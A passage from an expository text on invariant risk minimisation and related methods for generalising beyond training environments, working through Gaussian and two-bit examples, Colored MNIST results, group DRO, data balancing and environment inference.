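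Images raise a further problem because causation takes place between the things in front of the camera, not between pixels, and every pixel may depend on both the animal and the light. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain that no subset of the observed variables then isolates the cause. For example, if one observes only X₁ + X₂ and X₁ − X₂, neither gives X₁ on its own, and using both brings in X₂ as well. Adding the two and halving the result gives X₁, but finding this requires searching over combinations of the variables instead of subsets.

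### Invariant risk minimisation

IRM searches for such combinations. A *representation* Φ turns the input X into features, and a *classifier* w (so called even when Y is a number) turns the features into a prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues say that Φ elicits an invariant predictor if a single w, applied to these features, is optimal in every environment.

For squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the optimal prediction is the expected value of Y given the features. The definition therefore amounts to

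$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h]$$

for every pair of environments e and e′ and every feature value h that occurs in both. In the cow example, a representation that reports only grass fails, because the probability that a grassy picture shows a cow differs between the two countries. A representation that reports the animal's shape passes.

IRM looks for the most accurate predictor that meets this condition:

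$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}$$

$\mathcal{E}_{tr}$ is the set of training environments, and w∘Φ means applying Φ first and then w. The sum is the total training risk. The constraint requires that no other classifier $\bar w$ does better than w on the same features in any single environment. The problem has two levels because checking one candidate Φ requires solving a separate minimisation in each environment.

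Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, treat the search for an invariant predictor as a game. Each environment has its own classifier, which is adjusted to lower the risk in that environment, and the prediction uses the average of all the classifiers. They prove that, for a wide range of nonlinear classifiers, the invariant predictors correspond exactly to the points where no environment's risk can be lowered by changing its classifier alone.

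### From IRM to IRMv1

Arjovsky and colleagues simplify the problem in four steps. First, they replace the constraint with a penalty, which is λ times a measure of how far w is from optimal in each environment. A larger λ puts more weight on invariance relative to accuracy.

The second step is to choose that measure. If w is linear and the loss is squared error, the optimal classifier in environment e has a formula:

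$$w_e = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$$

The squared distance between w and w_e, the optimal classifier for environment e, is a poor penalty because it can grow as the representation approaches the correct one. Take the features X₁ and cX₂ with w = (1, 0), the correct predictor, in the environment with σ² = 10. The number c controls how much of X₂ the representation includes, and c = 0 removes it. The squared distance is 1.65 at c = 1 but 83 at c = 0.1, because the optimal classifier needs a larger coefficient on cX₂ when c is smaller. The distance grows without limit as c approaches zero and vanishes only at exactly zero, so gradient descent would move c away from the right answer.

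Multiplying through by the matrix removes the inverse and leaves the *normal equations*, which w satisfies exactly when it is optimal. The penalty becomes the amount by which w violates them:

$$\big\| \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]\,w - \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y] \big\|^2$$

In the example this equals 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at c = 0.

Third, they fix w. Otherwise, dividing all the features by 100 and multiplying w by 100 would reduce the penalty by a factor of 10,000 without changing the predictions. In principle, fixing w doesn't limit which predictors can be learned, because the representation can absorb any invertible change to w.

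Fourth, they reduce w to the single number 1.0, so that Φ itself outputs the prediction. For linear predictors with convex, differentiable risks, they prove that a coefficient vector v is an invariant predictor for some linear representation exactly when

$$v^\top \nabla R_e(v) = 0 \quad \text{in every environment.}$$

In other words, making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller by a common factor would not reduce the risk in any environment. With squared error and one output, the violation of the normal equations is half the derivative of the risk with respect to w. The derivative also exists for other losses, which gives the general form, IRMv1:

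$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{tr}} \Big[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\, \big\|\nabla_{w|w=1.0}\, R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training risk of the predictor Φ. The second is the squared gradient of that risk with respect to the multiplier w, evaluated at w = 1.0. Arjovsky and colleagues estimate this second term without bias by multiplying the gradients from two separate random batches, since squaring a single noisy gradient would add its variance to the estimate.

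IRMv1 is easier to compute than IRM, but its penalty is weaker. The penalty tests only whether rescaling the predictor's output helps, so a predictor that always outputs zero incurs no penalty even if the average of Y is not zero. Arjovsky and colleagues rely on the risk term to rule out such solutions, but it does not always do so. The problem also remains non-convex, so the result can depend on the starting point.

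### Three kinds of invariance

"Invariance" can refer to the distribution of the features, to Y given the features, or to the risk. In the three-equation example, X₁ is the correct feature, but when σ² rises from 10 to 20, it meets only one of the four requirements below.

| What must stay the same | Does X₁ meet the requirement? |
|---|---|
| Distribution of the features | No, the variance of X₁ rises from 10 to 20 |
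| Expected value of Y given the features | Yes, it is always X₁ |
| Full distribution of Y given the features | No, the noise variance rises from 10 to 20 |
| Risk under squared error | No, it rises from 10 to 20 |

IRM requires the second, and invariant causal prediction requires the third. Many methods of *domain adaptation*, which use unlabelled data from the test environment, require the first, and this can exclude the right predictor. Suppose that cows make up half of the pictures in one country and 90% in another. If the features a classifier uses have the same distribution in both countries, it must label the same share of pictures "cow" in both. A classifier that is perfect in the first country labels half the pictures "cow", so its accuracy in the second is at most 60%. A classifier based on shape would be perfect in both. Arjovsky and colleagues use the same proportions but give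 a limit of 20%, which would be correct if cows made up 10% of the pictures in the first country.

A refinement matches features across environments separately within each class. This could work on Colored MNIST, where the mix of digits is the same in every environment. But if one environment had more ones and fewer fours, the mix of shapes within the low-digit class would differ between environments, and the method would penalise a representation that captures shape correctly.

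Equal risks do not imply a stable relationship either. In the earlier example with slopes of 1 and 3, the robust solution has the same risk in both environments, even though its slope isn't optimal in either. Risk extrapolation (REx) nevertheless uses equal risks as its training signal.

### Stable relationships that are not causal

Arjovsky and colleagues allow valid interventions to change the amount of noise in Y, within a finite range, because this does not alter the best prediction. Without this limit, every predictor would have infinite worst-case risk, although subtracting a suitable baseline for each environment would also solve this. They state that a predictor is invariant across all valid interventions exactly when it uses only the direct causes of Y to predict Y.

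The training data contain only a few of these interventions, and Ahuja and colleagues note that other invariant predictors may then exist. In the table for invariant causal prediction, the regression on X₁ and X₂ together is stable when only the variance of X₁ changes. IRM would select it over the regression on X₁ alone because it is more accurate, but it would fail if someone intervened on X₂. The number of environments needed to exclude such predictors depends on how the environments differ.

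A predictor that uses no features can also be stable. In the three-equation example, Y averages zero in both training environments, so always predicting zero is invariant there, though nearly useless. This prediction stops being optimal if someone sets X₁ to 5. IRM includes the training risk in its objective partly to avoid such predictors.

Some stable relationships have no obvious causal direction. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature in every experiment but doesn't identify any one of them as the cause. Peters and colleagues deliberately leave the word "causality" out of their main assumption, and their guarantee holds for any set of variables that satisfies the assumption. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) finds that using only some of the stable features can give a lower worst-case risk than using all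 of them.

Researchers can test, at least in part, whether a relationship is stable across the training environments, but not whether it will remain stable in a new one. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that one can say anything non-trivial about unseen environments without assuming that it will.

### The limits of support

The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the range of values that can occur. A mechanism may be the same in every environment and still be unknown outside the support of the training data. Suppose that a drug's effect equals its dose for doses from 0 to 1, and that all the training environments use doses in this range. Above 1, the effect might continue to rise at the same rate, or it might level off. Both possibilities fit the data, but at a dose of 5 the effect would be 5 in the first case and 1 in the second.

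Christiansen and colleagues assume that the training data determine the causal function within their support, and that the interventions either preserve the influence of hidden causes on X or include one that removes it. They show that generalisation is then possible for any intervention that keeps X within the training support, even if the function is nonlinear. It is also possible beyond the support if the function's values inside determine its values outside, as they do for a straight line. If the function only has to be continuous, every predictor can be arbitrarily far from the best possible worst-case risk when interventions move X outside the support.

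In a middle case, the function may take any smooth form, but its slope never exceeds some limit K. Two such functions that agree on the support can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ from it. If all the interventions remove the influence of hidden causes, the worst-case squared error is therefore within 4K²δ² of the best possible. With K = 2, this margin is 4 at a distance of 0.5 and 16 at 1, so the guarantee soon becomes too weak to be useful.

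IRM's claim about "all values of σ²" therefore depends on linearity as well as causation. In the training environments, X₁ rarely goes beyond ±13. At σ² = 10,000 it is often beyond ±100, and only the assumption of a straight line justifies a prediction there. A wrong assumption about the form of the relationship can also hide a real cause. If Y = X² and X is symmetric around zero, the best line through the origin has a slope of zero in every environment, so a linear method discards the only cause.

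Support also limits the test for invariance, because the test compares conditional expectations only at feature values that occur in more than one environment. If every photograph from one country carries a watermark and none from the other does, a representation that includes the watermark shares no values between the two countries. It therefore meets the condition automatically, whatever else it contains, and a flexible enough classifier can apply a different rule in each country. Restricting the classifier w to a simple form, as IRM does by making it linear, makes it harder to fit separate rules.

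Other assumptions about the function also allow some extrapolation. *Holomorphic* functions are so smooth that their values in a small region determine them everywhere. For these, *Into the danger zone* (2026) proves rates at which the error falls as the amount of data grows, even for inputs well beyond the training range, but using the estimators requires knowing roughly how far the test inputs extend. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) relies on noise being added before the function is applied, as in Y = g(X + noise). When X is near its largest observed value, the noise sometimes pushes the sum past that value, so the training data contain some information about g there.

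## What does each approach learn from the same two environments?

The three-equation example is small enough to solve exactly. Below, s stands for σ², so X₁ has variance s, Y is X₁ plus noise of variance s, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have s = 10 and s = 20, with equal amounts of data from each.

### The risk of a linear rule

A linear rule predicts Y as a₁X₁ + a₂X₂. If N_Y and N₂ are the noise terms in Y and X₂, the error of the rule is

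$$Y - a_1X_1 - a_2X_2 = (1-a_1-a_2)\,X_1 + (1-a_2)\,N_Y - a_2\,N_2.$$

The three terms on the right are independent and average zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

$$R_s(a_1,a_2) = s\,\big[(1-a_1-a_2)^2 + (1-a_2)^2\big] + a_2^2$$

In a single environment, the weights a₁ = 1/(s+1) and a₂ = s/(s+1) give the lowest risk, s/(s+1), which is always below 1. When s is 10 or 20, almost all the weight goes to X₂, because X₂ differs from Y by noise of variance 1, whereas X₁ differs from Y by noise of variance 10 or 20.

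### What pooled and robust training learn

The risk is linear in s for any fixed rule, so pooled training on equal amounts of data minimises the risk at the average, s = 15. It gives X₁ a weight of 1/16 and X₂ a weight of 15/16.

For robust learning with zero baselines, the noisier environment is always the worst, because the expression in square brackets cannot be negative. Minimising the risk at s = 20 gives weights of 1/21 and 20/21. If the baseline is the variance of Y, which is 2s, the quieter environment becomes the worst, because the rule leaves a larger fraction of the variance unexplained there. The weights are then 1/11 and 10/11. With the best achievable risk as the baseline, the weights are about 0.066 and 0.934, close to the pooled solution.

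The choice of baseline hardly matters here. Because the risks are convex, any robust solution is the best rule for some mixture of the two environments. Every mixture has an average s between 10 and 20, so its best weight on X₂ is between 0.909 and 0.952, and no baseline can move the weight outside that range or reduce it to zero.

### What IRM learns

Applied to the risk above, the condition behind IRMv1, that no rescaling of the predictions lowers the risk, reads

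$$s\,\big[(a_1+a_2)(a_1+a_2-1) + a_2(a_2-1)\big] + a_2^2 = 0.$$

This must hold at both s = 10 and s = 20. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the expression in square brackets must be zero, so a₂² must be zero too. With a₂ = 0, the bracket reduces to a₁(a₁ − 1), so a₁ is 0 or 1. The two possible rules are to always predict zero, which has a total training risk of 60, and to predict X₁, which has a total training risk of 30. IRM therefore selects X₁, the causal rule, even though each environment on its own strongly favours X₂.

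IRMv1 uses a penalty instead of an exact condition, and the penalty is very weak near the right answer. If X₂ has a small weight b, a suitable a₁ reduces the total penalty across the two environments to 0.8b⁴ before multiplication by λ. Relying slightly on X₂ therefore adds very little penalty but noticeably lowers the training risk. The rule that minimises the IRMv1 objective still gives X₂ a weight of about 0.46 at λ = 100, 0.12 at λ = 10,000 and 0.03 at λ = 1,000,000.

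The cause is the changing noise in Y, which Arjovsky calls an "added difficulty" of the example. Suppose the noise in Y had variance 1 in both environments, and the noise in X₂ had variance 10 in one and 20 in the other. The smallest penalty would then be 0.8b²(1 − b)², which at b = 0.1 is 81 times as large as it is with the changing noise in Y. Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations of many-dimensional versions of the example. IRM's mean squared error in the weights on the effects of Y was 0.001 when the noise in those effects varied between environments, and 0.10 when the noise in Y varied.

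Arjovsky and colleagues ran such simulations first, with ten causes, ten effects and three training environments. They chose λ using one of the training environments, not test data. In most of their set-ups, IRM's weights were orders of magnitude closer to the true causal weights than those from pooled training, although accurate causal weights do not guarantee accurate predictions.

### Does the invariant rule work well at every noise level?

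Arjovsky and colleagues remark that IRM's predictors work well here for all values of σ. Readers can check this against the table, which shows each rule's risk at four noise levels. Only the middle two levels occur in training.

| Rule | Weights on X₁ and X₂ | s = 0.1 | s = 10 | s = 20 | s = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.063 and 0.938 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 4.8 |
| Robust, zero baselines | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 3.2 |
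| Robust, variance of Y as baseline | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 9.1 |
| Invariant | 1 and 0 | 0.10 | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Always predict zero | 0 and 0 | 0.20 | 20 | 40 | 2,000 |
| Best rule for that environment | varies | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 1.0 |

If "work well" means a low risk, the remark is mostly wrong. The invariant rule has a risk of s, while the robust rule with zero baselines has a risk of about 0.907 + 0.0023s. The invariant rule therefore has the lower risk only when s is below about 0.91, far below the training range. Above that, the robust rule is better, however far s rises beyond the training range.

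The remark has some merit at low noise levels. At s = 0.1, the robust rule has nine times the risk of the invariant rule and does worse than always predicting zero. The remark is also more plausible if we compare the rules by the share of the variance of Y they explain. The invariant rule explains exactly half at every noise level. The robust rule explains 95% at s = 10 and 98% at s = 20, but its share is negative below s = 0.45.

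A rule that explains a constant share of the variance can still have a risk that varies with s. The rule with constant risk ignores X₁ and outputs X₂, which gives a risk of 1 at every s. REx would favour that rule here because it makes the training risks more equal. Krueger and colleagues derive the same outcome when only the noise in Y varies.

### When something changes X₂ itself

The case for the invariant rule rests on interventions on X₂. Suppose someone cuts the link between Y and X₂, so that X₂ becomes an independent variable with mean square m. The risk of a linear rule is then

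$$s\,(1-a_1)^2 + s + a_2^2\,m.$$

At s = 10, replacing X₂ with independent noise of variance 1 leaves the invariant rule's risk at 10 but raises the robust rule's risk from 0.93 to almost exactly 20, the same as always predicting zero. Setting X₂ to a million raises the robust rule's risk to about 900 billion. That risk grows without limit as X₂ increases, whichever baseline is chosen, because every robust solution gives X₂ a weight of at least 0.909.

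This is why Arjovsky and colleagues find that robust and pooled training have an infinite worst-case risk over all valid environments. The infinite risk comes from the interventions on X₂. In their explanation, they mention environments with small noise, where the correlation with X₂ disappears, but low noise alone adds less than 0.91 to the risk of the robust rule.

Moderate changes to X₂ do not reverse the ranking. If X₂ still follows Y but with more noise, the robust rule has the lower risk until the noise variance exceeds 1.1s, which at s = 10 means a rise from 1 to 11. If X₂ equals k times Y plus the usual noise, the robust rule is better at s = 10 for any k between about 0.32 and 1.73. Either rule may therefore be better outside the convex hull, depending on what has changed and by how much.

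Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, turned the example into a benchmark that tests this kind of intervention. Their version has five causes and five effects of the target, and three training environments with σ² at 0.1, 1.5 and 2. At test time they keep the same noise levels but shuffle the effects between examples, which breaks their link to the target. For comparison, they train an "oracle" on data with the effects already shuffled, where the effects don't help predict the target. The table gives the mean squared errors on the shuffled test data.

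| σ² | Pooled | IRMv1 | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.62 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | 14.25 | 11.98 | 11.27 |
| 2 | 24.22 | 21.27 | 19.93 |

IRMv1 closes most of the gap to the oracle. Aubin and colleagues chose its settings by the error on unshuffled data from the training environments, so this result does not depend on access to the test data. The result also holds when they mix the ten inputs with a random rotation, so that no single input is purely a cause or an effect. They did not include group DRO in the comparison.

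The same benchmark contains a simplified version of the cows and camels problem, in which the animal features are scaled down to a hundredth of the size of the background features. The oracle makes no errors on this version, but IRMv1 mislabels 42% to 50% of the test cases, slightly more than pooled training. Classifying by the animal alone requires very large weights, which gradient descent reaches slowly. With enough background features, a network can also fit the training data almost perfectly without using the animal, and a penalty computed from training error is then close to zero.

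### The same contrast with two bits

Catastrophic failure is easy to construct in the Gaussian example because its input is unbounded. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) analyses a smaller example in which every variable is bounded. The target Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The first input X₁ equals Y, except that its sign is flipped 25% of the time in every environment. The second input X₂ also equals Y, except that its sign is flipped with a probability b that depends on the environment. The two training environments have b = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The loss is half the squared error, so always predicting zero has a risk of 0.5.

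We can find the invariant rule by checking each possible set of inputs. The expected value of Y given only X₂ = 1 is 0.8 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. Given both X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1, it is 0.93 and 0.85. Given only X₁ = 1, it is 0.5 in both environments. So a rule that passes the invariance test must ignore X₂, and the best such rule predicts 0.5 when X₁ is 1 and −0.5 when X₁ is −1.

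Pooled training predicts the average of Y for each combination of inputs in the combined data. Robust learning fits the environment with b = 0.2, where any rule that relies on X₂ has a higher risk than in the other environment. The variance of Y is the same in both environments, so using it as the baseline doesn't change the result. The first two columns of numbers show the predictions for X₁ = 1, and the predictions for X₁ = −1 are their mirror images.

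| Rule | X₂ = 1 | X₂ = −1 | Risk at b = 0.1 | Risk at b = 0.2 | Risk at b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.89 | −0.31 | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Robust | 0.85 | −0.14 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.834 |
| Invariant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Robust learning lowers the worst training risk, as intended, but only slightly, from 0.269 to 0.264. It helps more at b = 0.9, though its risk there is still much higher than that of always predicting zero. Both improvements come entirely from lower confidence. When the two inputs disagree, the pooled and robust rules both take the sign of X₂, so they classify every case identically. Both are wrong 10%, 20% and 90% of the time in the three environments, while the invariant rule is wrong 25% of the time in each.

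No reweighting of the training environments would change those decisions. In any mixture, X₂ is wrong between 10% and 20% of the time, less often than X₁, so the best classifier follows X₂.

The risk of the robust rule is 0.1007 + 0.8151b, so the invariant rule is better once b exceeds about 0.34. If we count only classification errors, the threshold is lower, at b = 0.25. In this example, the invariant rule becomes better when the spurious feature is moderately less reliable than it was in training, even if the feature has not reversed.

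### The price of invariance

Both examples show how much the invariant rule increases risk when the test environment resembles the training environments. In the two-bit example, its risk is about twice that of the robust rule at b = 0.1 and 1.4 times at b = 0.2. The increase is far larger in the Gaussian example, where the invariant rule has s + 1 times the lowest achievable risk, which is 11 times in one training environment and 21 times in the other. This is because X₂ nearly determines Y.

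Whether the invariant rule justifies its higher risk when no damaging shift occurs depends on how likely such a shift is. In the two-bit example, if the next environment has either b = 0.2 or b = 0.9, the invariant rule has the lower expected risk when the probability of b = 0.9 is above roughly one in five. In the Gaussian example at s = 10, the probability that someone replaces X₂ with unit noise would have to be nearly one in two. But if X₂ could get stuck at a million, a probability of one in a hundred billion is enough. A user who doesn't know which of these shifts to expect cannot decide from the training data, since none of them occurs in it.

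The same trade-off appears when a hidden variable causes the shift. In *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance*, Oberst, Thams and colleagues (2021) give the example of socioeconomic status, which affects both a person's current health X and a later health outcome Y. The data may not record socioeconomic status, and its distribution can differ between places. Let every coefficient and every noise variance be 1, and let the variance of the hidden variable be v.

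Least squares trained at v = 1 finds a slope of 1.5 for predicting Y from X, with a risk of 1.25 + 0.25v. A slope of 2 cancels the hidden variable's influence out of the error, so its risk is 2 at every v. That is higher than the risk of least squares until v reaches 3, three times its training value. The causal rule differs from both. Its slope is 1, the direct effect of X on Y, and its risk is 1 + v. When Oberst and colleagues simulate many test distributions, they also find that rules built for large interventions do better than least squares when the interventions are large and worse when they are small. They argue for choosing a strength of intervention to guard against, instead of guarding against every strength.

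### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is an image version of the two-bit example, with the digit's shape as X₁ and its colour as X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues flip some of the labels before choosing the colour, so the colour is an effect of the label that the network has to predict. A network that predicts from colour averages 85% accuracy in training and 10% in the test environment, while one that predicts from shape can reach 75% in every environment.

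Unlike in the two-bit example, the network has to learn to recognise the digits, whereas the colour is obvious from the start. Arjovsky and colleagues tested pooled training and IRMv1 on small fully connected networks. Krueger and colleagues later added robust learning and V-REx, a version of REx. The table combines both sets of results, in per cent, and includes the standard deviation or margin reported for test accuracy.

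| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 87.4 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| Robust | 88.9 | 22.3 ± 4.6 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 ± 0.9 |
| Pooled, on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Best possible invariant rule | 75 | 75 |

Pooled and robust training both end up following the colour, roughly as the two-bit calculation predicts. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) also reports that the accuracy of pooled training collapses when the colour reverses. No rule can average more than 85% on fresh images from the two training environments, so networks with training accuracies of 87% and 89% must have memorised some of the flipped labels. Their test accuracies are above the 10% that following the colour alone would give, so they do not follow it in every case.

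IRMv1 comes within about six points of the network given no colour information, but it does not become fully invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues compared how often a given output of the IRMv1 network went with each label and found that the frequencies still differed between environments, mostly for very confident outputs. They suspect that the training data contain too few such cases to estimate the difference well. V-REx's advantage over IRMv1 is smaller than the spread of the IRMv1 results, so it is only weak evidence that V-REx performs better.

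These methods also work only if the two training environments differ enough. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied that difference on Colored MNIST. When the environments did not differ, accuracy on the worst group stayed low even with more data. As the difference grew, both pooled training and IRM improved, and IRM improved more.

More seriously, the IRMv1 hyperparameters behind the headline result were chosen using the test environment. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues tried random settings for IRMv1 and kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest, but chose the settings for pooled training arbitrarily. Krueger and colleagues reused the IRMv1 settings for V-REx and mark their results as tuned on the test set. The 66.9% therefore shows that IRMv1 can find a network that mostly ignores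 colour, but not that someone without test data would have picked that network.

Kamath and colleagues repeated the comparison with squared error and 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 still had clearly lower test losses than pooled training, which suggests that test-set tuning does not explain all of its advantage. But the network they picked by performance on the training environments had a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero.

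Krueger and colleagues also report results under a stricter protocol, which holds out each of the three environments in turn and selects settings using only data from the other two. Average accuracy on Colored MNIST was then 52.0% for pooled training, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx, so the invariant methods no longer had a large advantage. These averages are not comparable with the figures in the table above, because only one of the three tests holds out the reversed colour pattern.

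Selection is hard here because ignoring colour lowers accuracy in the training environments. On validation data from those environments, a network that follows colour scores about 85% and one that follows shape scores at most 75%. Anyone who selects by that score will choose the network that follows colour, whatever the training method was. Ignoring colour helps only in an environment that the developer does not have.

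More recent work keeps the test environment out of the selection. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) validates on the training environments alone. *GRIT* (2025) validates on images in which the colour disagrees with the label 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, and saves the 90% environment for the final test. Adding the 30% environment makes a difference only if selection is based on the worst case. An average over the three validation environments still favours colour, which is right 80% of the time, over shape, which is right 75% of the time. In the 30% environment, colour is right only 70% of the time, so shape is the better choice.

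## When does training for the worst mixture find the stable relationship by itself?

In the two-bit example, robust learning followed X₂ because X₂ was wrong less often than X₁ in both training environments, and so in every mixture of them. The result changes if X₂ is usually right in one training environment and usually wrong in the other.

### Environments on opposite sides

Suppose X₁ is still wrong 25% of the time everywhere, but X₂ is wrong with probability b = 0.1 in one training environment and b = 0.9 in the other. In an equal mixture of the two, X₂ is wrong half the time and carries no information about Y. The best rule on that mixture is therefore the invariant rule, 0.5·X₁, whose risk is 0.375 in every environment. It is also the robust solution, because for any rule f

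$$\max_e R_e(f) \;\ge\; R_{mix}(f) \;\ge\; R_{mix}(0.5X_1) \;=\; 0.375 \;=\; \max_e R_e(0.5X_1).$$

The first step follows from the earlier bound on mixtures, and the second holds because no rule has lower risk than 0.5·X₁ on the equal mixture. So no rule has a lower worst-case risk than 0.5·X₁. Under squared error, the best prediction for each input is unique, so every other rule has a higher worst-case risk.

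The training values of b only have to lie on opposite sides of 0.5. With 0.1 and 0.6, for example, weights of 20% and 80% give a mixture with b = 0.5. With the original values of 0.1 and 0.2, the weights would have to be −3 and 4.

Pooled training also finds 0.5·X₁ if the two environments happen to supply equal amounts of data. If 90% of the data come from the first environment, the pooled value of b is 0.18, so the predictions follow X₂ and are wrong 90% of the time in the second environment. The robust solution doesn't depend on how much data each environment supplies, and nobody has to specify in advance which input is spurious.

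The same proof works whenever the hull contains a distribution in which the spurious features add nothing to the invariant rule and the invariant rule has the same risk in every training environment. The three-equation example meets neither condition, because X₂ is useful in every mixture and the invariant rule's risk is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

The condition on risk is easy to overlook. Let Y equal X₁ plus noise, and let X₂ equal Y plus noise in one environment and −Y plus noise in the other. X₁ and the noise terms have variance 1, except that the noise in Y has variance 3 in the second environment. On a 3:1 mixture of the first and second environments, the best linear rule is X₁ alone. But robust learning with zero baselines gives X₂ a weight of −0.27, because a negative weight reduces the risk in the noisier environment, lowering the worst training risk from 3 to 1.75.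 Subtracting each environment's noise variance from its risk restores the invariant rule, if the variances are known. Risks can differ even when the noise variance doesn't. Kamath and colleagues construct a feature whose relationship with Y never changes, but whose risk still varies because the feature is zero more often in some environments than in others.

### The same data in four groups

Few datasets come with environments in which the spurious correlation reverses, but dividing the same examples differently can create environments whose convex hull includes the reversed correlation.

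We can pool the original training environments, b = 0.1 and b = 0.2, and group the examples by label and colour (the value of X₂) instead of by source. Colour agrees with the label in two of the four groups, which hold 85% of the data, and disagrees in the other two. Weights of 5% on each agreeing group and 45% on each disagreeing group produce the test environment, b = 0.9. This environment was far outside the hull of the original two, but regrouping the same examples makes it an interpolation. An equal mixture of the four groups makes colour useless, and 0.5·X₁ has a risk of 0.375 in each group, so the proof applies again and group DRO returns the invariant rule.

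Sagawa and colleagues divide Waterbirds this way, with background in place of colour, so their success there is not evidence that robust learning extrapolates. Giving these four groups to IRM wouldn't help either. Every example in a group has the same label, so no useful feature predicts Y in the same way across groups.

The new division requires someone to know the spurious attribute and label every training example with it. Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO can tolerate some errors in how the groups are specified. Leaving a group out is riskier. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) considers a population in which one group is present in the data but unlabelled, and finds that training on the labelled groups may do nothing for the omitted group or may raise its risk.

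If a group is missing from the data, no weighting can include it. If both disagreeing groups are removed from the two-bit example, copying X₂ has zero risk in every remaining group, so it is the robust solution. If only the group with Y = 1 and X₂ = −1 is missing, the invariant rule and a rule that always predicts −1 when X₂ = −1 both have a worst-case risk of 0.375, so the robust objective does not favour either. But the second rule misclassifies the whole missing group.

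*Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) compares the usual version of Waterbirds, where bird type and background are 95% correlated, with one where the correlation is 100% and no bird appears on the wrong background. Worst-group accuracy under pooled training falls from 64.9% to 46.4%, and two methods that emphasise difficult examples without group labels lose 15 and 18 points. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) analyses a similar case mathematically, with Gaussian features, and finds that pooled training typically does worst on the unseen groups.

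### Balancing the groups

In the two-bit example, the worst mixture for the learner has equal shares of the four groups. Ordinary training on a dataset with equally many examples of each group would therefore also find 0.5·X₁, without adaptive weights. In Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, this balancing gave most of group DRO's gain on images but none of it on MultiNLI.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tested this on four datasets in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. Sagawa and colleagues used three of them. In the fourth, CivilComments, the task is to predict whether an online comment is toxic, and the attribute is whether it mentions an identity such as religion or gender. They balanced groups either by drawing examples from small groups more often (reweighting) or by discarding examples until every group was as small as the smallest (subsampling).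 The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Classes reweighted | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Groups reweighted | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Groups subsampled | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
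| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group DRO's lead in the average comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling averages 82.2% and group DRO 81.3%. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that MultiNLI differs because negation words appear in few of its sentences, so the spurious correlation is mild and strict balancing sacrifices too much to remove it.

Subsampling does this well with very little data. On Waterbirds, the balanced set keeps 224 of the 4,795 images. Subsampling also depends much less on regularisation than reweighting and group DRO do. When Idrissi and colleagues restricted the choice to weakly regularised models, subsampling's average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 12 for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO. This is consistent with the earlier result that weights stop mattering once a network fits every example, because discarding examples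 changes what the network has to fit.

The row for pooled training may be the most surprising. It reaches 85.5% on Waterbirds, within two points of group DRO and far above the roughly 60% that Sagawa and colleagues found. Model selection probably explains much of the difference from Sagawa's result, because Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings and chose both the setting and the stopping point by worst-group accuracy on group-labelled validation data. When they chose by average accuracy instead, every method lost 10 to 24 points. Group labels therefore helped more in choosing a model than in training it, where they added about four points over the best method that trained without them.

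### Inferring the division

If nobody has recorded the spurious attribute, an algorithm can try to guess the division from the mistakes of an ordinary model. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, do so in three steps:

1. Train a reference model on the pooled data.
2. Hold that model fixed and assign the examples to two environments so that the IRMv1 penalty of the reference model is as large as possible.
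3. Train a new model on the two inferred environments, with IRM or group DRO.

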